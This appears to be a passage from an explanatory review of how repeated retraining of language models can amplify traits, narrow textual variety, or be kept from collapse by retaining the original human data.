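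Carrying the weights forward changes the prior itself, because each round of training starts from the weights the previous round produced. In a simplified example, a model shows a trait in 10% of its answers, and each round of preference training doubles the odds of the trait. After five rounds that build on each other, the share reaches 78%. If every round starts again from the original weights, the share never rises above 18%. Building on the previous round resembles the case described earlier of learners who pass on their full beliefs but count the same evidence again each time.

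But resetting the weights does not prevent every kind of drift. Guo, Wu and Yiu reset them in each generation, and rare constructions still lost most of their variety because the text itself had narrowed.

The loop's direction then depends on which answers are selected. In Roe and colleagues' preference training, the rejected answers always came from the original model, so the procedure pushed against the prior. The result is evidence that retraining can amplify a tendency, but not that it returns a model to its original preferences. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, the longer answers could come from the writer's tendency or the ranking model's preference. The effect of asking for concise answers suggests that the ranking model contributed at least partly.

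None of these three retraining experiments measured whether the models' factual statements became less accurate. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* cites a 2023 study in which answers stayed correct while their variety declined, so accuracy and variety can change separately in retraining, as they do in rewriting. It also cites work from 2024 in which models avoided collapse when developers added each generation's text to the existing data instead of replacing that data. The original human text then stays in the training set, much as a question stays in the prompt of a revision loop.
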